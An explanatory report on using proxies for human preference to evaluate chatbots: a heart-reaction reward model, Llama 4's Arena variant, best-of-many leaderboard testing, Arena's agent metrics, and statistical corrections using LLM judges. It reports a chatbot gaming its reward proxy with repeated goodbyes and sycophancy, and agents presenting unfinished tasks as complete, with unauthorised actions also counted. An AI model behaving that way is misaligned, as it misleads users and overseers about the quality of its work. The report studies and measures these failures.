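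Han and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to compare two replies from labels on single replies. They took a public dataset of human choices between replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it by whether the person had chosen it. A model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking preferred replies than one trained on the full pairs. But the main difficulty with hearts is that a model can succeed by learning which prompts attract approval. This test removed that difficulty because every prompt was equally likely to get either label.

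The love model nevertheless predicted hearts very well. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, Han and colleagues averaged its scores over replies to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the averages with the change in the rate of hearts each version had produced in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With ten versions, the 95% interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, and even a correlation of 0.80 would make the model useful for predicting hearts before a release.

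None of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used reward models for helpfulness and safety, and two also used the love model. They compared the three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on the love model | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
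|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The love model's average score had risen by 18% and 33%, so it still predicted the direction and rough size of the change after training had optimized for that score. A million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts, so the 95% intervals for the two increases in hearts are wide, at 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many prompts and give many hearts.

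Percentage changes in the helpfulness score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary, so the differences in score are more informative than the 4% and 16% losses that Han and colleagues report. If the scores are on the usual Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 means the helpfulness model predicts that annotators would prefer the original version's answer to the heavily weighted version's about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the lightly weighted version. Both versions were also slightly less safe, with unsafe replies to a set of test prompts rising from 11.4% to about 12.8%.

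The most visible fault was that the chatbot kept saying goodbye. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, probably because people give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the chatbot learned to produce such replies. The heavily weighted version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Their replies didn't get longer, so a check for length bias would have missed the problem.

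Hearts also measured only part of what makes a reply good. The love model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the love model to screen new versions only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They also suggest counting the love score only when the helpfulness score is high, but did not test this.

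The love model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. The mistake was assuming that more hearts meant better conversations, and the heavier weight made that mistake easier to see.

### Llama 4 on Arena

Arena's ratings use human votes, but a developer who relies on them to predict what its own customers will like is using them as a proxy. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick to the public just as a different model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, reached second place on Arena's leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies seen on Arena.

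Meta had labelled the Arena version experimental, but Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Arena's statement on his blog (Willison (2025)). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said it would add the public version to the leaderboard. The experimental model's rating may have fairly measured how much visitors liked it, but customers could learn little from that rating about the model available to them.

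Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 in the first three months of the year. Arena did not require developers to publish every score, so a company could test many variants and publish only the best result. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on Arena, and they say their experience submitting models prompted the study.

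### Reporting the best of several scores

A developer can gain rating points this way even if all its variants are equally good. Suppose it submits ten identical copies of a model with a true rating of 1200, and each copy gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Ignoring ties, the standard error of each copy's win rate is 0.5/√3,000, or 0.91 percentage points. Near an even match, one rating point corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points of win rate, so the standard error of the rating is 0.91/0.144, or 6.3 points. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-rated copy will average about 1210.

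The table gives the expected inflation in rating points for other cases.

| Identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

These amounts are small compared with the gap between a strong and a weak model, but they can change which model ranks first, since the top two models were 7 points apart in late November 2026.

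Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the top variant's lead is real. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, and the best will be about 45 points above the average variant. On average, 80% of that lead (400/500) is real, so the developer gains 36 points by finding a variant that voters prefer and 9 points by luck. A rival that submits a single model gets neither benefit, even if its models are just as good on average.

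Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena objected that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error and so did not show a real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that reports only its best score benefits from such random differences.

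Arena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, although more variants should produce a larger gain. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require their measured scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, about ten times the random error after 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique written in Arena's defence, argues that the simulation's result depended entirely on the spread its creators chose and mixed real differences between variants with luck. Arena's simulation of 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each found a gain of about 11 points. The calculation above gives 14, or 12 if a third of the votes are ties, so Arena's figure is a reasonable estimate of the part of the gain due to luck.

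Arena also said that this inflation disappears as new votes arrive. If Arena pools old and new votes, a model chosen after 3,000 votes keeps half its inflation after 3,000 new votes and a tenth after 27,000. If it counts only votes cast after the choice, the inflation disappears at once, but the rating is less precise at first.

A developer that finds a variant Arena's visitors really do prefer keeps that advantage when new votes are collected. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, Arena called helping models suit millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". Whether this is positive depends on how closely the preferences of Arena's visitors match those of the developer's customers, which was the problem with Llama 4.

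Singh and colleagues also found no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only some companies knew they could run several at once. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

Private tests also give developers data about what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained a small model three times, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training data from Arena. Its win rate against a Llama model on Arena-Hard was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, while its scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly. Arena pointed out that an LLM judge, not people, decided those wins. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a model on Arena-like prompts, but the gain in human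 votes could be much smaller. Some gain is plausible because 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

In September 2025, Arena began to mark a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before its release, and to remove the mark only after it had collected enough new votes. By April 2026, Arena also had rules to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. A developer that wants a score before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two models differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

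Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, for example to three. The 2026 policy does neither. Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't like. Fresh votes can correct the published rating, but outsiders still can't see how many attempts preceded it.

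### Arena's business and its measures of agents

Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. Arena earns this money by selling an evaluation service, launched in September 2025, to AI developers and other businesses. Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue may not recur. Some of the ranked companies have also invested in Arena, according to TechCrunch (2026), which put its value at $1.7 billion.

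One reason to think Arena is independent is that its ratings would lose most of their commercial value if customers thought a company could buy a higher place. Voters also don't know which models they are judging, and Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data. But it releases only a fraction of the votes, so outsiders cannot recompute the full leaderboard.

*Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, from the investment-research site Sacra, describes a risk to trust even if the scoring is sound, because the companies that pay for private tests also compete in the public rankings. None of these accounts describes a case in which payment changed a rating. But paying for more tests could still help a company earn a higher place honestly, because Arena shares conversations from private tests with the developer, who can learn from them what voters like.

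Arena has also added measures that do not depend on a vote between two answers. It uses them to rank AI agents on work such as writing code or preparing documents. Arena began with five measures:

- whether the user marked the task a success;
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages;
- whether the agent fixed a mistake when the user pointed it out;
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command;
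- whether it tried to use a tool that did not exist.

Arena assigns the model in each session at random. A model's score on each measure is its average result minus the average that a randomly chosen model would get. This comparison provides the control group that the GPT-4o release lacked. The system recorded about 160,000 tasks in one week, which can reveal even small differences. Even with random assignment, a model can affect which users press a button, so the users who respond to one model may differ from those who respond to another.

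Two of the measures soon proved faulty. One was steerability, the score for fixing mistakes, which counted only the turns after a user had corrected the agent. Suppose agent A makes 5 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 3 when corrected, while agent B makes 30 and fixes 24. B would score 80% and A 60%, although B's users had to correct it six times as often. On 30 September, Arena began to count every turn it could judge, so getting things right the first time now helps a model's score.

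The measure of recovery from failed commands had the same weakness, since an agent that never failed got no credit. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even one with a different purpose, and treated some correct tests and empty searches as failures. On 12 October, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command, as identified by an LLM judge. Many models changed position. The new score is better designed, but it depends on the judge's accuracy, which Arena would need to check against human reviewers. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* show that Arena retired the measure of non-existent tools in November.

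User approval can also overstate how much of a task an agent finished. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a task undone and present it as complete, and a user who doesn't notice may mark it a success. Arena's Alignment Index, announced in its *Product Changelog* on 8 October, counts such deceptive completion along with unauthorised actions and false attribution. The index can lower the ranking of an agent that users like but should not trust, provided that Arena can detect the failures its users miss.

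### Where the cases differ

OpenAI used clicks both to train its model and to test it, and Meta trained on predicted heart reactions and then counted the actual ones. Developers do much the same when they pick a variant by its private Arena votes and then advertise its Arena rating. In each case, the second measurement could show whether people responded to the model as predicted, but not whether their response was a good guide to what they needed.

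These problems have different causes and need different remedies. Arena's steerability score was a weak proxy from the start, and would have favoured error-prone agents even if no developer had tried to raise it. More data would only have made the wrong ranking more precise. Meta's love model was useful for comparing existing chatbots and did limited harm at a low weight, so the main fault was optimising for it too strongly, as in the overoptimisation experiments. Private testing inflates scores when only the highest of several is reported, even if the measure is good and the model is well trained. Votes collected after the model is chosen correct this inflation.

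The other two cases are harder to classify. Meta tuned Llama 4's Arena version for voters, ran many private tests, and then released a different model, so fresh votes on the Arena version would have corrected only part of the problem. The user clicks OpenAI trained on may have been a weak guide to users' interests, or a useful guide that got too much weight. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same model several times with different weights on the clicks, as Meta did with hearts, and measure sycophancy separately each time.

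## Checking and correcting a proxy with a few human labels

A developer with a few hundred human votes can use them to measure a proxy's error, then subtract that error from the proxy's result on a much larger set of response pairs. How many human votes this saves depends on how closely the proxy matches individual votes.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the general method, which builds on an older technique from survey statistics. The developer runs the proxy on many pairs without votes and on a small set that people have also judged, and calculates

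corrected win rate = proxy's win rate on the unlabelled pairs + (human win rate − proxy's win rate on the labelled pairs)

Suppose the proxy picks model A over model B on 60% of 10,000 pairs. On 400 other pairs, people prefer A 52% of the time and the proxy picks it 59% of the time. The proxy overestimates A's win rate by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 7, or 53%.

This estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the proxy is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled pairs are random samples from the same source and the developer did not fit the proxy to the 400 votes. A proxy fitted to those votes will look more accurate on the 400 labelled pairs than on the other 10,000, so the correction will usually be too small.

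With n labelled and N unlabelled pairs, the standard error is

√(variance of (human vote − proxy verdict)/n + variance of proxy verdict/N)

A choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0. If the proxy agrees with people on 67% of the labelled pairs, the human vote and the proxy's verdict differ by 1 on the other 33%. The variance of the difference is then 0.33 − 0.07², or 0.325, and the variance of the proxy's verdicts is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The standard error is √(0.325/400 + 0.24/10,000), or 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 47% to 59%.

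The 400 votes alone would have given 52% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the correction made the estimate less precise. The proxy disagrees with people so often that its errors add more noise than the extra 10,000 pairs remove. With evenly divided votes and an unlimited supply of unlabelled pairs, this form of the correction is more precise than the votes alone only if the proxy agrees with people on more than 75% of pairs.

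Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the proxy a weight, λ:

estimate = human win rate + λ × (proxy's win rate on the unlabelled pairs − proxy's win rate on the labelled pairs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the proxy. The best value is Cov(votes, verdicts) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(verdicts)], which the developer can estimate from the labelled pairs. In the example it is 0.33, so the estimate becomes 52 + 0.33 × (60 − 59), or 52.3%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The 10,000 proxy verdicts add about as much precision as 50 more votes would.

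### How little a weak proxy saves

When unlabelled pairs far outnumber labelled ones, the best weight on the proxy lets n human labels give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without it, where ρ is the correlation between human votes and proxy verdicts. If people and the proxy each choose A half the time, ρ = 2a − 1, where a is the fraction of pairs on which they agree.

| Pairwise agreement | Correlation | Labels go further by | Labels that replace 1,000 |
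|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% | 960 |
| 67% | 0.34 | 13% | 884 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 33% | 750 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 96% | 510 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 426% | 190 |

On votes between chatbots, proxies are usually near the top of this table. According to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of 39,716 non-tied Arena votes, which would increase the effective number of labels by about 16%. The agreement ceiling also limits this gain. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, a proxy with no information about who is voting can increase the effective number of labels by at most a third.

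Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, reached similar figures with real votes. Off-the-shelf proxies saved up to 12.2% of the labels, and proxies tuned on human votes saved up to 24.8%. The tuning used votes on other models, which many developers already have. When the proxy was a reward model, they converted its two scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the size of the gap between the scores counted. Because the saving depends only on ρ, a developer can estimate it from a small pilot before paying for the full set of labels.

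The same rule applies when people rate responses instead of choosing between them. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested it on six sets of rated machine translations. When two systems translate the same text, ρ is the correlation between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their proxy scores. Comparing systems on the same texts generally took fewer ratings than comparing them on different ones. Even a proxy that tends to score the worse translation higher can reduce the number of human labels needed, because λ can be negative.

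### A limit on what judges can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of labels needed. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- People and the judge both score each output 0 or 1.
- The labelled outputs are a random sample.
- The method of combining labels and verdicts gives an unbiased estimate.
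- The judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs earn a score of 1.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge gives the right verdict on 90% of its answers. In the best case, the judge's only mistakes are rejecting correct answers. It then rejects 20% of the answers, half of them wrongly, and matching the precision of the resulting estimate without the judge would take 1.8 times as many human labels. In the worst case, the judge's only mistakes are accepting wrong answers. It then accepts every answer, so its verdicts save no labels, even though 90% of them are right.

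The last assumption fits tests of correctness better than preference votes. In a vote, the model's score is its win rate, which is a poor measure of whether it is more capable than the judge. If A wins 52% of votes and the judge agrees with 67% of them, the assumption fails and the theorem does not apply. The general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies and is far stricter here, capping the gain at 13%. In an evenly divided contest, a judge would need more than 85% agreement to save over half the labels.

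Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit from real data. When GPT-4 judged the six models in MT-Bench, the limit was always below two, so the judge could not halve the number of labels needed, though for some models it came close. On MMLU, the limit rose above two only when strong judges assessed a much weaker model, except in one test where the judge gave probabilities instead of verdicts and the limit was slightly above two. Larger savings are possible if judging is easier than doing the task. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit doubles to four.

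### Tests of whether a judge can replace a rater

Some developers would rather check a judge once and then use it without further human labels. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for deciding whether to do this. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether that person or the judge agrees better with the remaining annotators.

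Suppose the annotator left out is Ana. On 100 pairs, the judge matches the other annotators at least as well as Ana does on 80, and she matches them at least as well as the judge does on 75. They do equally well on 55 pairs, which count for both. Because a judge is cheaper, the test subtracts an allowance from Ana's 75%: 10 points if she is a crowd worker, 15 if she is a skilled annotator and 20 if she is an expert. The judge beats her if its 80% is significantly above the reduced figure. It passes the test if it beats at least half the annotators, after an adjustment for making several comparisons. Because of the allowance, a judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

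Calderon and colleagues tested six language models as judges on ten datasets. With the right prompt, at least one model passed on nine of them. None passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people chose between chatbots' answers. This is weak evidence against judges, because only two experts on average had labelled each MT-Bench item, so the test compared the judge and the omitted expert with a single other person, whose choices may have been unusual. Disagreement among annotators generally makes this test harder to pass.

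The method also has to follow individual annotators across many items, which rules out sites like Arena, where most people vote only a few times. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement, though their test still needs at least three human labels per item. The AltRA-Test, from November 2026, works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
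2. Measure how far the three labels agree beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
3. Replace one of the three labels with the judge's and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times. The judge passes if the loss of agreement stays within the allowed margin in at least 95% of the samples.

The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − human agreement). If human agreement is 0.30, replacing a label may lower agreement by up to 0.07.

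Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). Counting each judge's best prompt raised this to 95, but choosing the best of up to five prompts after seeing the results overstates the judges' performance. One image dataset had known correct answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. The test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

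A pass means little when people barely agree with one another. If a judge that picks labels at random replaces one person in a panel of three, only the two remaining people still show any real agreement, so the panel's overall agreement falls to about a third of its old value. If human agreement was 0.30, it drops by 0.20, well over the margin of 0.07, and the judge fails. If human agreement was 0.05, it drops by only 0.03, which is within the margin of 0.095, so the judge passes. In simulations, random judges began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1.

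Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. When choices between two responses are evenly divided, this means two people agree 60% of the time. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs, such as generated images, videos and speech, fell below this level. Passing the test on such data shows only that swapping in the judge does little to reduce agreement that was already low.

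A judge can also pass overall while matching some groups of people poorly. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four judges passed when tested against all annotators. Only one of them, Gemma-3-12B, also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. A failure can come from too little data or from a real mismatch, but in either case the overall pass is no evidence about that group.

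Neither test shows that a judge will choose the right model. A bias that barely changes overall agreement when the judge replaces one label in three can still determine which of two closely matched models wins.

### Errors that more pairs do not reduce

A developer who relies on a judge alone will usually report an interval based on the number of pairs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows why such intervals are too narrow. A different judge or a reworded prompt would have given a different win rate, and that variation does not shrink as the developer adds pairs. Leaving out interactions, the variance of the estimate is

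variance between pairs/number of pairs + variance between prompts/number of prompts + variance between judges/number of judges

With one judge and one prompt, the last two terms stay the same size however many pairs there are.

Messing had three judges score 4,676 Arena pairs with five versions of the prompt, then simulated developers who each used only one judge and one prompt. The target was the average result over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. The developers' 95% intervals contained the target about 95% of the time with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

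A small difference between set-ups can produce such a drop. Suppose each combination's win rate typically differs from the average by 1.4 points. With 100 pairs, the sampling error is 5 points, so the difference hardly matters, and the interval succeeds 94% of the time. With 2,000 pairs, the sampling error is 1.1 points and the success rate falls to 78%. With 10,000 pairs, it would be about 49%.

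Averaging over all 15 combinations also improved agreement with the human voters, but the gain depended on the scoring method. Agreement rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked the better of two answers. Part of the larger gain probably comes from the coarse scale, since a single judge often gives both answers the same rating, while an average of 15 ratings can separate them. If 72.5% agreement held for all pairs in an evenly divided contest, a set of human labels would give the precision of about 25% more labels, rather than 13% more, but this would take 15 times as many judge calls.

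Messing recommends a small pilot with several judges and prompts to find out which causes most of the variation. In a separate analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for under 0.5%, so adding a second judge would have helped far more than adding a second prompt. MLCommons, which publishes the safety benchmark used in that analysis, paid for Messing's work, and Messing has since accepted a job at Google DeepMind.

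Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, and Messing's wider intervals measure uncertainty about the judges' preferences rather than people's. Prediction-powered inference addresses both problems. The developer uses the same judge and prompt on the labelled and unlabelled pairs, so the correction removes the average error of that judge and prompt, whatever its cause.

### Choosing between two models

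Suppose a company wants to replace its current model with a new version if users prefer it. Before collecting votes, it should decide on the judge, the prompt, the groups it will examine and the number of labels. If it checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as the interval excludes 50%, it will too often find a winner by chance. If the smallest lead worth acting on is 53% to 47%, the company would need votes on about 1,070 pairs for the usual 95% margin of error to exclude 50%. With a proxy at 67% agreement and 10,000 unlabelled pairs, it would need votes on about 950.

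A pilot of 200 labels gives a rough indication of whether the proxy is worth including. If the correlation in the pilot is 0.34, the 95% interval for the share of labels saved runs from about 4% to 21%. The pilot labels can count towards the final total if the company keeps the same set-up and sampling method.

To create the labelled pairs, the company should sample prompts at random from those its users send and have both models answer each one. Voters see the answers in random order, without the models' names. The voters should resemble the company's users and should not have supplied votes used to fit the proxy. For a fixed number of votes, a new pair adds more information about the win rate than a second vote on an old pair. The company might still ask three people to judge the same 100 pairs to measure how much people agree.

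Labeling only the pairs on which the judge seems unsure produces an unrepresentative sample. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a sound way to focus on those pairs. The developer gives uncertain pairs a higher chance of selection, then weights each label by the inverse of that chance. If the developer labels 20% of the uncertain pairs and 5% of the clear ones, each label on an uncertain pair counts as 5 pairs and each label on a clear one counts as 20.

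Suppose the company collects 1,000 votes, spread evenly over four kinds of prompt that are equally common among its users:

| Prompts | People preferred A | Proxy preferred A | Proxy's error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60% | 61% | +1 |
| General questions | 57% | 60% | +3 |
| Other languages | 55% | 57% | +2 |
| Coding | 44% | 58% | +14 |
| All | 54% | 59% | +5 |

If the proxy preferred A on 60% of the 10,000 unlabelled pairs, the corrected estimate is 54.3%, with an interval of 51% to 57%, so people prefer A overall. But the proxy's measured error in each group has a margin of about 7 points, or 9 after allowing for four comparisons, so its error on coding is too large to be chance. Users with coding questions may well prefer B. The company should stop using the proxy for coding and collect more human votes there, since another 250 would cut the margin on the human win rate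 from 6 points to just over 4.

The groups also matter if the mix of prompts changes. If 60% of a customer's prompts are coding and the rest are divided evenly, A's estimated win rate is only 49% based on the human votes, but still 59% based on the proxy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can be biased or unstable when a judge is more reliable on some parts of the test set than on others, and allows for separate error rates.

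The company can also compare pairs in which A's answer is longer with those in which it is shorter. A judge's preference for length isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may share it. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), adjusting for length made a judge worse at finding the best summaries in a dataset where people's scores also rose with length. The adjustment helped only when people did not share the judge's preference.

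The correction is valid only for the models, judge and prompt used to produce it, because a judge's error can differ between models. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) tries to avoid new votes by estimating judges' errors from older models, and tests this by treating each of 20 Arena models in turn as new. Such a method can save time when the new model resembles the old ones, but it cannot detect an error that the judge makes only on the new model. The company also needs fresh votes if it trains A on the proxy's scores or uses them to select A's answers. Methods such as PACE try to predict the effect of that optimisation, but so far only for very mild selection.

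After the release, the company should keep asking people about a random sample of pairs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if the chance of asking people about a pair of models shrinks towards zero, estimates of that pair's win rate lose their usual precision, even with help from a judge. With 200 new votes a month, the margin on the proxy's error is about 8 points, so one month of votes can reveal only a large change, and detecting a smaller one takes several months. If the proxy's correlation with new votes falls below about 0.2, it saves less than 4% of the labels, and the company should go back to counting votes alone.
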